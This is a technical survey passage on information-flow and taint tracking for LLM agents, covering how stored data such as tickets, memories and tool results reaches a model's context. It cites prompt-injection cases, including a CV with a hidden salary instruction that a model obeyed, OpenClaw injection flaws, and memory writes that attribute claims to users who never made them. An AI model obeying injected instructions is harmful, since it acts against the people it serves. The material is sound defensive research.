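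Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, built a taxonomy of what model calls do to their inputs. NL/PL stands for natural language and programming language, and the boundary between them is the point where program data enters a prompt. The taxonomy has five levels, shown here with the paper's examples:

| Level | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| L4: wording survives | "GDP of France" | A sentence containing that phrase |
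| L3: meaning survives | "fix the login bug" | "Resolve the authentication issue" |
| L2: compressed | A 500-word document | A two-sentence summary |
| L1: reduced to a signal | A product review | "4", a sentiment score |
| L0: blocked or absent | "You are a helpful assistant" | No trace of the text |

A yes-or-no answer belongs to L1. If the support agent reads a long ticket and writes only "refund requested: yes", almost all of the ticket's text is gone, but the ticket has still reached the memory file because whoever wrote it chose the answer.

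The current version of the taxonomy divides these levels into 25 labels, and one placeholder can have several. PRISM, the analyser built on the taxonomy, treats a placeholder as unused only if each of its labels is one of four: the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability to use it, or refused the request. An answer based mostly on common knowledge still counts as using the placeholder, because the placeholder may have set the topic.

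To test the taxonomy, Xu and colleagues took prompts from open-source Python programs, filled in plausible values and recorded a model's outputs. Three language models from different companies then labelled 8,119 pairs of placeholders and outputs. Each model could revise its labels after seeing the others' reasons, and a label counted if at least two of the three supported it. Their agreement was 0.77 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On 200 pairs that two of the researchers also labelled, agreement among all five was 0.72. The final labels put 93% of the pairs in the "used" group and 7% in the "unused" group.

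The researchers also tested whether PRISM could predict which placeholders would let an attacker influence a dangerous operation, such as running a database command. Human reviewers had judged 353 combinations of placeholder and operation and found 110 real flows. Assuming that all data survives the model call gave 100% recall and 31.2% precision. PRISM's best version had 93.6% recall and 72.5% precision.

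Most of that gain in precision probably came from PRISM's second step, in which a language model checks whether the output can reach the operation through the program's code. Only 30 of the 353 combinations had the "ignored" label, and reviewers judged four of those to be real flows. In a separate test, only 32 of 295 files had a variable that appeared solely in unused placeholders, so the taxonomy also often leaves an analysis with nothing to remove.

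Whether data survives a model call can change when the prompt changes. The researchers reproduced six prompt injection flaws in OpenClaw before and after the developers fixed them. Before the fixes, the model used the hostile text in all six cases. Afterwards, it ignored the text in five and refused the request in one. The path that brought the text into the context stays on the map whether or not the model uses the text.

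Using language models to label every call is slow and expensive. A later paper with some of the same researchers reports that each labelling model needed about 10,400 tokens, 13 seconds and four cents per placeholder.

### Attention

The later paper, *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), replaces the labelling models with measurements from inside the model that processed the prompt. It relies on attention, which is how a transformer combines information from different parts of a text. Most language models are transformers.

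A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it through a series of layers. Most of the work in a layer happens at each position separately. The exception is attention, which each layer performs with several components called heads. For an output position *t*, a head gives every earlier position *i*, and *t* itself, a weight *a*ₜᵢ and adds up what those positions contribute:

*a*ₜᵢ = softmaxᵢ(*q*ₜ · *k*ᵢ / √*d*)

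*o*ₜ = *W*ₒ Σᵢ *a*ₜᵢ *v*ᵢ

The query *q*ₜ, the keys *k*ᵢ and the values *v*ᵢ are lists of *d* numbers calculated from each position. A position gets a high weight if its key matches the query, and it contributes its value to the total. Softmax makes the weights positive and add up to 1. *W*ₒ is a fixed table of numbers that converts the total into the head's result, *o*ₜ.

Now suppose that the numbers at an earlier position *s*, written *h*ₛ, change slightly. The effect on the head's result is:

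∂*o*ₜ/∂*h*ₛ = *a*ₜₛ *W*ₒ [*W*ᵥ + (*v*ₛ − *ō*ₜ) *q*ₜᵀ *W*ₖ / √*d*]

*W*ᵥ and *W*ₖ produce the values and keys, and *ō*ₜ is the weighted average of the values. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing what position *s* contributes, and the second is the effect of changing how much attention it receives. Both are multiplied by the attention weight *a*ₜₛ, so if that weight is zero, a small change at *s* has no effect on *t* through that head.

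Xu and colleagues extended this result across layers and proved that a placeholder can affect the output only if a chain of attention connects the two, possibly through positions in between. The theorem holds to first order, that is, for very small changes. It also covers only movement through attention, and some newer models have other layers that carry information between positions.

The theorem alone would rule out almost no data, because softmax gives every position at least a tiny weight. Anyone designing an analysis therefore has to decide how much attention is enough for data to count as surviving the model call.

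### Why the amount of attention doesn't settle the question

The researchers call the total attention on a placeholder its "reading". For a placeholder that occupies the positions *S*, the reading by one head from position *t* is:

*m*ₜ(*S*) = Σᵢ∈*S* *a*ₜᵢ

Heavy attention to the placeholder doesn't prove that the output uses it. A head can put nearly all its weight on a position without affecting the output, because *W*ₒ and *W*ᵥ together can cancel the contribution, or another head can cancel it. In one of the paper's examples, the model attended to both a query and a delimiter (text that separates parts of a prompt), but only the query affected the answer.

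Faint reading doesn't prove the absence of a flow either, because a placeholder's content helps determine how much attention it receives. The researchers constructed a head that gave a placeholder a weight of about two billionths, yet changing the placeholder's content would have raised that weight to nearly 1 and reversed the output. Similarly, a program might check a ticket for the word "refund" and do nothing when the word is missing. The ticket's text affects the result even though the program copies none of it. In practice, the researchers found no true flow with such faint reading. In Qwen3-8B, each of the 11,746 true flows received a reading of 1% or more from at least 11 of the 1,152 heads.

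Sightline therefore learns from examples which patterns of attention indicate use. It runs the recorded prompt and output through the model once and takes three measurements from each attention head: the average reading, the highest reading and the placeholder's share of the attention on the prompt. Logistic regression then combines these measurements into a score. In the delimiter example, the query scored +5.7 and the delimiter −6.7.

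### Setting a miss rate

The score still needs a cutoff. Sightline sets one with conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled examples to limit how often a system makes a certain kind of error. The examples come from different repository families, each consisting of a code repository and its copies. Sightline draws one true flow from each of *n* families and sorts the flows by score. For a target miss rate α, the cutoff is the *k*th lowest score, where:

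*k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋

With 999 families and a target of 1%, *k* is 10. A new true flow from a similar program is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 10 in 1,000 chance of falling below the tenth-lowest calibration score. With fewer than 99 families, *k* is zero and Sightline can't remove anything at this target. A developer with one agent is unlikely to have 99 separate families of labelled calls and would have to use someone else's.

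Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on 2,103 repository families that it hadn't seen in training. Between 12% and 14% of the placeholders did not reach the output, depending on the model. With a 1% target, Sightline missed about 1% of true flows and removed these shares of the spurious flows that conservative merge reports:

| Model | Calibrated on the same collection | Calibrated on another collection |
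|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6% | 56.2% |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 58.5% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 61.6% | 60.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 43.9% | 43.8% |

The best of the other methods removed between 22.4% and 37.7% when calibrated on the same collection. Sightline did worst on Nemotron, which uses attention in only 4 of its 42 layers.

Suppose a map covers 1,000 placeholders, 130 of which don't reach the output. Conservative merge reports all 1,000, for a precision of 87%. If Sightline misses 1% of the true flows and removes 60% of the spurious ones, it reports about 861 true flows and 52 spurious ones, for a precision of about 94%. Conservative merge therefore does fairly well on a single call, and most of its imprecision comes from applying it repeatedly. An agent may benefit more from Sightline than these programs did, since they averaged fewer than two placeholders per call site (a place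 in the code that calls a model) and an agent's context often contains a lot of irrelevant text.

### What the 1% covers

The guarantee is an average over call sites. Flows at the same call site share a prompt template, so Sightline tends to miss them together. An average miss rate of 1% could mean that Sightline misses nothing at 99 call sites and every flow at the hundredth. If the hundredth is the support agent's summarising prompt, Sightline will miss P6 every time.

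The 1% limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a worse cutoff. With a stricter cutoff that keeps the chance of exceeding 1% to at most one in ten, Sightline removed between 33.7% and 58.0% of spurious flows.

Sightline misses true flows more often when the model is very confident in its output. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B with a 5% target, it missed 10.1% of the true flows in the most confident fifth of cases. This matters for agents that write structured notes, because models are often confident in short decisions such as "refund requested: yes". Setting a separate cutoff for each fifth brought the miss rate within the 1% target in every fifth, and Sightline still removed at least 42.5% of spurious flows.

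The guarantee also depends on the analysed calls resembling the calibration data. Results held up on a second collection of programs, but both collections came from public repositories, and a language model had made up the placeholder values. A ticket that a customer writes to manipulate the agent isn't a random draw from such data. Agent sessions also differ from ordinary programs. When the researchers tested an agent, they recalibrated on its sessions with a 5% target, and Sightline removed half of the surplus labels.

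Which flows count as true is partly a matter of judgement, because three language models supplied the reference labels. To test Sightline without those labels, the researchers planted unique names, words, numbers and web addresses in prompts. Sightline found all 476 cases where the output repeated the planted value. Exact copies are probably the easiest flows to find, so this test shows little about how well Sightline detects data that a model has summarised.

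Many agents use closed models, which don't expose their attention. For these, Sightline can run the recorded text through an open model instead. This worked about as well as using the original model, but the test used the same four small open models as stand-ins for closed ones, with their reasoning modes turned off. The method also needs the complete prompt, which a developer doesn't have if part of it is encrypted, as in Codex's compacted conversations.

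### Measuring sensitivity instead

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, take a different approach. Geometric Information Flow (GIF) measures how much the probabilities of the next token would change if the numbers representing part of the prompt changed slightly. It expresses the result as mutual information, the amount that observing the output reveals about the change:

GIF = ½ log det(*I* + τ*M*), where *M* = *J*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*FWJ*

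Here τ is the size of the change and *I* is the identity matrix. *J* describes how the change affects the model's internal state, *W* turns that state into a score for each possible token, and *F* describes how changes in the scores affect the probabilities. The researchers proved that, for small enough changes, this quantity underestimates the true flow by at most a negligible amount.

GIF can identify which part of a prompt drove an output. In a hiring example, a candidate's CV contained a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the model did so. GIF attributed 82 bits of flow to the hidden instruction and 27 to the employer's criteria. In another example, an agent turned private notes into a public comment that mentioned a neighbour's name but not the address, and GIF attributed zero flow to the address.

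When the model is nearly certain of its answer, GIF can miss the data that decided it. With two possible tokens, *F* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of one of them. This product is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at *p* = 0.999. If a ticket makes the model 99.9% sure that the answer is "yes", GIF may therefore report almost no flow from that ticket. GIF's proof remains correct, because a slight change to the ticket would make little difference, but the map should still record that the ticket determined the answer.

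Xu and colleagues found this weakness in tests that measured AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random true flow above a random false one, where 50% is guessing. On the most confident fifth of outputs, Sightline scored between 90.9% and 96.0%, and the better version of GIF scored between 62.5% and 75.3%. However, they used their own implementation of GIF and tested it on a task it wasn't designed for.

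Štorek and colleagues designed GIF to detect agent sessions that break a security policy. At its best setting, it averaged an AUROC of about 91% on two sets of prompt injection tests but only 75% on a set of privacy leaks. The privacy result is more relevant to a context map because it concerns whether private data survives into an output. GIF seems more useful for investigating a suspicious action than for removing marks from a map.

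### Several calls in a row

Stored data often passes through more than one model call. For example, one call summarises a ticket, another merges the summary with older notes, and a third condenses the notes when the file gets too long. PRISM leaves such chains to future work. If an analysis misses the flow at any step, the data loses its mark and the analysis cannot trace it through later steps.

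If each call has the same miss rate α and the misses are independent, the chance of keeping a real path through *h* calls is (1 − α)ʰ:

| Model calls | Kept at a 1% miss rate | Kept at a 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 59.9% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 35.8% |

Misses at different calls may not be independent, because an agent may use the same summarising prompt at every step. But this makes little difference when misses are rare. With a 1% miss rate at each of five calls, the chance of losing the path is at most 5% however the misses are related, and only 1% if they all occur together.

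A bigger concern is that the rate may not stay at 1%, because the calibration data may not represent the input to later calls well. After the first call, the input is a model's summary instead of a customer's own words, and less of the ticket remains with each rewrite. A developer could keep the total below 1% over five calls, without assuming independence, by setting the target at 0.2% per call, but that requires at least 499 calibration families.

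Wrong marks persist too. If the analysis wrongly marks a summary as containing log data, any output that uses the summary gets the same mark, because the next step checks only whether the output uses the summary.

A developer who can repeat the model call has a safer option. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced a response, then regenerates the response with only those messages in the context. If the support agent saves the second version of its summary, the application logs can't have reached it directly, because they weren't in the prompt. They could still have affected which messages were kept.

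## Tracking labelled data while the agent runs

A developer can also find context paths by recording what a working agent reads. In dynamic taint tracking, the software attaches taint marks, here called origin labels, to data as the agent reads and processes it. Just before each model call, the software logs the label of every block of text in the context. The log shows what actually entered the context, whereas static analysis has to allow for every possible tool call and search result.

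For one call in the support agent, the log might contain these entries:

| Block of context | Origin label | Path it confirms |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Customer's display name | P5 |
| Memory file | Memory file, tickets | P1 and P6 |
| Staff member's request | None | None |
| Result of `open_ticket` | Tickets | P2 |
| Three search results | Help articles 14, 52 and 90 | P3 |
| Result from the vendor's server | Vendor's log server | P4 |

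The memory file has two labels because the agent wrote a summary of a ticket to it during an earlier session. The "tickets" label appears only if the software kept it when the agent summarised the ticket, saved it and restored it in the new session.

### Logging at context assembly

All context paths meet where the software assembles the prompt, so that is the best place for the log. A log of tool calls would omit the memory file and the display name, because the agent program loads both without a tool call. A log of complete prompts would contain all the text but wouldn't show where each part came from.

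Tracing a block back to its store also requires records from earlier steps. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose a record for each of eight kinds of transfer that an agent's software carries out. Five of them matter most for a context map:

| Transfer | What the software records |
|---|---|
| A tool result arrives | Its source, labels and hash, and the tool call that produced it |
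| Context assembly | Hashes of instruction files, tool descriptions and retrieved memories, and decisions about which memories to admit |
| Compaction | Which identifiers and user constraints the summary kept or dropped, and a pointer to the full transcript |
| Memory write | IDs, hashes and labels of the source text, and the writer's identity |
| Merging of memories | IDs and hashes of the source text, and the entries that the new one replaces |

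A hash is a short value calculated from a text. The hash changes when the text does, so the developer can see from the log that a file changed between two calls, even though the log doesn't store a copy of it. Each record lists the blocks that went into and came out of the transfer, so the developer can trace a block in the prompt back through each step.

The software should attach the labels itself, because a model's account of what it read can be wrong and an attacker can write a false origin into a document. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the tool call that produced it solved the problem.

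The log needs protection too, since it may contain the same private data as the stores. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping full text in a separate store with restricted access. They also point out that the software must keep old conversation history as long as any memory derived from it exists. If the developer deletes the March conversations but keeps the notes the agent made from them, those notes can be traced back only to the memory file.

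### The FIDES label rule

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, from Microsoft, presents FIDES, a planner that labels data so that it can block unsafe tool calls. A planner is the part of an agent program that decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. FIDES's labels normally record whether data is secret and whether it is trustworthy. The same rules work for other labels if the software can combine any two of them with a "join", written ⊔. For a context map, a label can be a set of store names and the join can be set union, so {tickets} ⊔ {articles} = {tickets, articles}.

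Here is the label rule of the basic planner, rewritten in plainer notation:

```
1  planner(history h with label L, new message m with label ℓ):
2      h' = h followed by m
3      L' = L ⊔ ℓ
4      if m is a user message or a tool result:
5          query the model with h', labelled L'
6      if m is a request to call tool f with arguments args:
7          call f(args), with f and every argument labelled ℓ
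8      if m is a final answer r:
9          return r, labelled ℓ
```

- **Line 1:** The planner receives the conversation so far and the newest message, each with its label.
- **Line 2:** It adds the message to the history.
- **Line 3:** It joins the two labels. A join never removes anything, so the history keeps every label it acquires.
- **Lines 4 and 5:** After a user message or a tool result, the planner sends the whole history to the model. A developer who wants a context map should write the log entry here.
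- **Lines 6 and 7:** If the model has requested a tool call, the call and its arguments take the label of that request.
- **Lines 8 and 9:** A final answer keeps the label it arrived with.

Lines 7 and 9 use the label of the newest message, ℓ. This label is rarely more selective than the label of the whole history, because the loop that runs the planner applies conservative merge to each model reply.

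The loop also labels tool results:

ℓᵣₑₛᵤₗₜ = ℓ𝒻 ⊔ (⊔ ℓₐ for each argument *a*) ⊔ (⊔ τ(*x*) for each *x* in *R*(*f*))

ℓ𝒻 is the label of the call, and ℓₐ is the label of an argument. *R*(*f*) is the set of stored items that the tool may read, and τ(*x*) is the label of each one. Everything the tool may write, *W*(*f*), receives the same label as the result.

Suppose a staff member asks the support agent to open ticket 812, look up the refund policy and calculate 15% of 80. To keep the trace short, assume that the system prompt contains no stored data:

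| Step | New message | Its label | Label of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The staff member's request | {} | {} |
| 2 | The model requests `open_ticket` | {} | {} |
| 3 | The tool returns the ticket | {tickets} | {tickets} |
| 4 | The model requests an article search | {tickets} | {tickets} |
| 5 | The search returns an article | {tickets, articles} | {tickets, articles} |
| 6 | The model requests a calculation | {tickets, articles} | {tickets, articles} |
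| 7 | The calculator returns 12 | {tickets, articles} | {tickets, articles} |
| 8 | The model gives its final answer | {tickets, articles} | {tickets, articles} |

From step 3 onwards, every message has the "tickets" label. The number 12 has it too, even though the staff member supplied both figures. Methods that estimate what a model used can reduce this label creep.

The article in step 5 has the "tickets" label because the model had read the ticket when it wrote the search query. The ticket may have affected which article the search returned, but the article contains none of the ticket's text. A developer can distinguish the source of a tool result from what may have influenced it by logging two fields for each result, the stores that the tool read and the labels of its arguments.

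The defaults in FIDES need changing before it can serve as a mapping tool. It normally gives the system prompt and the user's first message the lowest possible label, trusted and public. In the support agent, the system prompt contains the customer's display name, and the memory file also loads at the start. If the developer kept this default, the log would omit P1, P5 and P6.

### Hiding data from the planner

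The full version of FIDES limits label creep by keeping some data out of the main model's context. If a tool result would add a label to the history, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then call a tool to send the variable's contents to someone without reading them itself. FIDES can do this for individual fields, so a ticket's number could stay visible while the customer's text goes into a variable.

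When a task requires a model to read the hidden text, FIDES can pass the text to a separate, isolated model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The label then records the format as well as the origin, because a yes-or-no answer can carry much less of the ticket than a paragraph can.

When the ticket is hidden from the main model, its path on the context map ends in the isolated model's context instead. The software should log both models' contexts, or the map will omit the only model call that receives the customer's words.

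With its security checks switched off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic planner on AgentDojo because of the mechanism it uses to hide data. A developer who only wants a log can leave the data visible and avoid this loss.

### Keeping labels between sessions

Suppose the agent summarises ticket 812 in its memory file on Monday. The summary has the label {tickets}, but the software keeps labels only in working memory, so they disappear when the program stops. On Tuesday the agent loads the file, and the software labels the text {memory file} instead. The log now confirms P1 but has no record of P6.

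The formal rules of FIDES assign labels to stored data through τ and *W*(*f*). But τ is itself a table that the software has to save. Ouyang and Hou (2026) write in *MemLineage* that planners such as FIDES lose their labels when a model turns old data into a new memory.

Their own system stores the label in the same record as the memory. The record includes the writer, a trust level, a hash of the original data and a list of "parents", the entries that were in the context when the agent wrote the new one. A digital signature covers the whole record, so nobody can change the label unnoticed. When the agent retrieves a memory, the software checks the signature and places the text between two markers that show its ID and trust level. The code that assembles the context can copy the ID and trust level into the log.

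MemLineage also estimates how much each parent influenced the new memory. If no parent scores above a chosen threshold, MemLineage treats the memory as trusted. That rule could remove a real path from a map, so the developer should use the full list of parents, whatever their scores.

Labels are easiest to lose in summaries. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory systems preserve the difference between a user's own statement and a claim from elsewhere. They built 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated something directly, such as a preference. In the other, the same claim came only from a tool result or the assistant, and the user never adopted it.

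They ran the conversations through 49 combinations of memory-writing instructions and language models. In 48 of them, at least one claim that the user had never made became a memory that read like the user's own statement or decision. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it saved none of those claims. Across all the combinations, the systems left out 74.0% of the claims, saved 8.2% with their source intact and 17.8% without it, so more than two thirds of the saved claims had lost their source.

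In a version of the test that required the model to save the claim, telling it to preserve the source cut errors from 55.8% to 9.9% of cases. Because some errors remained, developers shouldn't rely on the wording of a memory to show where it came from.

Zhan and colleagues had more success with separate labels. A language model picked the message that best supported each new memory, and ordinary code turned that message's role into a label. These labels matched the reference labels for 98.7% of 4,453 memories. A context map could use the same method to trace the message to the tool call and then to the store. But the method picks only one main message for each memory, so a note that combines a ticket with a log entry would lose one of its origins. For a map, the model should list every message that contributed.

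The software can also avoid mixing text from different origins. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately, or replacing old tool results with placeholders instead of summarising them. According to their review, agents using placeholders solved as many tasks on a coding benchmark as agents using summaries, at lower cost. With placeholders, the remaining text keeps its original labels because no model has rewritten it.

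If the developer splits a long note into five passages for a new search index, each passage needs a copy of the note's label. It also helps if old entries never change. In *PerMIT* (2026), the software can't relabel a block of memory. If a user confirms that an untrusted text is correct, the software copies the text into a new block with a trusted label and leaves the original unchanged. A log entry that names a block therefore always refers to the same text and label.

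### How SPA carries labels across queries

*SPA* builds this kind of storage into the agent's design. Its planner runs once for each user query and writes a complete plan before any tool starts. FIDES, by contrast, returns to the planner after every tool result. Once SPA has carried out a plan, it saves each value that came from a tool or from an isolated model, and splits the saved item into three parts:

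- the value itself, such as the text of an invoice;
- its confidentiality and integrity label;
- a description for later planners, which includes the data format, the reason for the step, the meaning of the result and the query that led to it.

Suppose a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice, and on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". Tuesday's planner sees the description but not the invoice. It writes a `retrieve` step that names the saved item, and SPA restores the label along with the value:

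λ(*x*) ← Σ(α) ⊔ *pc*

Σ(α) is the saved label of item α, and λ(*x*) is the label of *x*, the variable that now holds the item's value. The term *pc* is the label of the circumstances in which the step runs. For example, if the plan is to pay the invoice only when an email contains the word "approved", the payment step also takes the email's label. This records the email's influence even though none of its text is used in the payment.

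SPA is useful for mapping because the `retrieve` step identifies the exact item that the earlier query saved. On path P6, SPA's records would show which saved ticket went into the model call that produced the summary, and which later query retrieved that summary. They wouldn't show whether the summary used the ticket, because SPA relies on conservative merge.

The saved values stay out of the planner's context, but the descriptions enter it, and so do records of earlier queries. Both are stored data and need entries in the map. If a plan has the isolated model read a saved value, that model's context needs an entry too.

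The researchers tested SPA on 97 AgentDojo tasks, each split into several queries. When an earlier result was available, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. The checks reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%, mostly because SPA rejects any plan that uses untrusted data in an action requiring trusted data. A developer who only wants to map data flows could record these flows without blocking them.

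### NeuroTaint's provenance graph

NeuroTaint, built by Cai and colleagues, analyses recorded sessions after they end. Its records form a provenance graph. Each node is a tool call, with its arguments, labels and session number. Each edge carries a label, the type of evidence for the flow and a confidence score.

When the agent writes to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels in a metadata field next to the stored value. NeuroTaint saves the whole graph to disk at the end of the session and reloads it in the next one. It restores the labels from the metadata when the agent retrieves the value. In one example, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on the first day and includes the figures in a report on the fourth. The restored labels connect the report to the original document.

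Cai and colleagues distinguish three classes of flow:

| Class | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit content propagation | Text from the source, or its meaning, appears in a later tool call | Shared wording or similar meaning |
| Implicit control influence | The source changes which tool the agent calls or how, but its content doesn't appear in the call | The call would change without the source |
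| Asynchronous provenance reuse | Data crosses a memory store or a session boundary before the agent uses it | Saved labels, plus one of the two kinds of evidence above |

NeuroTaint looks for explicit content by comparing the source with the arguments of the later call. It checks for planted strings, shared character sequences and similar meaning, first in the whole source and then in separate passages. If it finds nothing, it gives a language model two versions of the session, one with neutral text in place of the source, and prompts the model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call.

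These comparisons concern what the agent does with data after receiving it. A context map needs to record a flow earlier, when the agent retrieves the data, because the retrieved data goes into the context. NeuroTaint restores the data's label at that point but doesn't report a flow, because the agent may never use the data.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues also created TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Data flows from a source to a sink in half of the scenarios and doesn't in the other half. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES using F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1:

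| Measure | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 92.1% | 50.5% |
| Recall | 93.5% | 54.0% |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |
| Flows found across sessions or agents | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| False reports when the texts only shared a topic | 14 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The results across sessions or agents are the most relevant to stored data, and they support saving labels. However, they group flows across sessions with flows across agents, and a message between two agents in one session may be easier to trace than a memory from an earlier session. NeuroTaint's recall was lowest for Mem0, the memory component that rewrites facts as it stores them, where it found seven of ten flows.

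NeuroTaint wrongly reported a flow in all 14 scenarios where the output only resembled the source. Such false reports would matter in a support agent, where a ticket, a help article and a note about refunds will often look alike, so similar wording is weak evidence that one came from another.

The comparison with FIDES needs some caution. Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the three flow classes that NeuroTaint detects, and they wrote and checked the labels themselves. FIDES enforces rules during a session and wasn't built to reconstruct flows afterwards. It reported nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. NeuroTaint's settings raised the similarity threshold from the usual 0.60 to 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If those policies applied to the scenarios without a flow, the higher threshold would have made false reports less likely.

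The sinks in TaintBench are tool calls such as sending an email, writing a report or running code. If a stored note enters the context but the agent makes no such call, TaintBench doesn't count a flow, even though a context path exists. NeuroTaint's F1 of 0.928 therefore doesn't measure how many context paths it would find. Other benchmarks don't measure this either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests the complete chain of provenance.

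### Paths that the recorded sessions never use

The main limit of dynamic tracking is that it shows only the paths an agent used while the software was recording. If one session in 1,000 uses a path, 1,000 independent sessions have a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. Some paths are even rarer, such as one that runs only when a payment fails or a customer writes in Finnish.

The records also depend on which model runs the agent. NeuroTaint's recall on TaintBench was 93.5% with GPT-4.1 mini, 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 52.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger models stopped some attacks before the final tool call, so there was no complete flow to find. A record made with one model may therefore not reliably show what the agent will do with another.

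Suppose the index on path P3 contains 500 help articles and a month of sessions retrieves 140 of them. The log confirms the path and shows which 140 articles were retrieved, but a new question could retrieve any of the other 360. The developer should therefore use the log to describe P3 and keep the static result that the search can return anything in the index. Comparing later logs with the map can reveal paths that both methods missed at first.

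SPA partly avoids this limit because it labels the whole plan before running it. If a plan has two branches, SPA labels the steps in both, although only one will run. This covers the alternatives within a plan, but not the plans that the model might write for other queries.

### Labels on opaque tools

P4 has a different problem. The rule for labelling a tool result needs *R*(*f*), the stores that the tool may read. The developer can find these stores in the code for `open_ticket`, but can write only {vendor's log server} for the vendor's server. The log entries will be correct, but they won't show whether the text came from a web server's log, an error database or another customer's data.

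SPA has the same gap, since the developer sets a fixed output label for each tool. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by including the files and databases behind tools in its graph, with a registry that describes each one. It assumes that tools behave as specified, so for a closed server the registry can be only as accurate as the vendor's description. A general command tool on the developer's own machine has the same gap, unless the software also records which files each command opens.

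| | P3: help articles | P4: application logs |
|---|---|---|
| What the label can name | The index and each article | The vendor's server and the tool |
| What the recorded sessions show | Articles that past searches returned | Text that the server returned |
| What remains unknown | Which articles future searches will return | Which stores the server reads, who writes to them and what else it can return |

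An opaque tool can also erase a label. Suppose the agent searches the vendor's logs for a phrase from a customer's ticket. The vendor's server saves the query in its log and returns that entry to the agent a week later. The entry includes the customer's words but is labelled only as coming from that server.

The developer can guard against this by treating the server as one store that every call may both read and write. In the FIDES rule, this store would belong to both *R*(*f*) and *W*(*f*). The first query would add "tickets" to the store's label, and everything the server returned afterwards would carry it too. Many of those labels would be wrong, but the log would no longer show the customer's words as coming only from the vendor.

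## Planting markers and watching where they surface

A developer can test for a path without waiting for a real session to use it. The developer writes a marker, a unique and harmless string such as `qhwzmkte`, into a store in a test copy of the agent. If the marker later appears in the context window, there is a path from the store to the window. The test needs no source code, so it also works on opaque tools such as the vendor's log server on path P4.

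### The procedure

The test copy should run the same software, settings and scheduled jobs as the live agent, with test accounts and made-up data. The developer then takes these steps:

1. Write a different marker to each store in the inventory through its normal input. For ticket text, this means submitting the web form as a customer would.
2. Check that the marker is in the store. If it never got there, its absence from the context later proves nothing.
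3. End the session and discard the conversation, but keep the stores.
4. Start new sessions and give the agent ordinary tasks. None of the requests should contain a marker.
5. Search the logged context of every model call for every marker.

The search itself is simple:

```python
# Where the developer wrote each marker
register = {
    "qhwzmkte": "tickets.body",
    "vrnxolpa": "customers.display_name",
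    "jtkwyfub": "help article 14, paragraph 3",
}

for call in context_log:
    for block in call.blocks:
        for marker, origin in register.items():
            if marker in block.text:
                report(origin, block.name, call.session)
```

The report includes the context block as well as the store, because one marker can confirm two paths. `qhwzmkte` confirms P2 if it appears in the result of `open_ticket`, and P6 if it appears in the memory file in a later session.

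The log must contain the full text of each call, not just hashes. The search also can't find a marker inside encrypted text, such as the encrypted item in Codex's compacted conversations.

### Earlier tests of web applications

Security researchers developed this kind of test for stored cross-site scripting (XSS). *Automatic Creation of SQL Injection and Cross-Site Scripting Attacks* (Kieżun, Guo and colleagues, 2009) presents ARDILLA, a tool that tests PHP websites using their source code. ARDILLA sends a request that writes to a database table, then another that reads from the same table. For each ordinary column, it adds one to hold the stored value's taint mark and retrieves the mark along with the value. If a marked value reaches a web page, ARDILLA repeats both requests with a test script in the first and checks whether the page has gained working code.

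ARDILLA found 68 vulnerabilities in five programs. Twelve were second-order, and a manual check confirmed all 12. However, its requests ran less than half of a program's code on average, and it couldn't find paths in the rest. It generated requests for one script at a time and couldn't simulate a visit to several pages.

*Detecting persistent vulnerabilities in web applications* (Amit and Tripp, 2015), a patent assigned to IBM, describes a way to choose requests that are more likely to make a stored payload surface. The method stores a test payload and detects where it landed. Static analysis then finds the code that reads from that location, the conditions for reaching that code, and the route from there to a sensitive operation. The method then runs the program again under those conditions to confirm the flaw. In the patent's example, the program reads the stored file only if a web request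 sets `admin` to true, so a tester who didn't know this could send many ordinary requests without seeing the payload.

The patent reports no test results, but its order of steps suits agents whose code the developer can read. Once a marker appears in a memory file, the developer can look up what reads that file and set up a session that meets the conditions for loading it. For example, OpenClaw doesn't load MEMORY.md in group chats, so a test that used only group chats would miss that file.

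The closest ancestor of the marker test is *Black Widow* (Eriksson, Pellegrino and Sabelfeld, 2021), a web scanner that works without source code. It types a new string of eight random lowercase letters into each input field and records where it put each string. It then looks for all the strings on every page it visits. If a string from one page turns up on another, the scanner records a connection between the pages and tests it for XSS.

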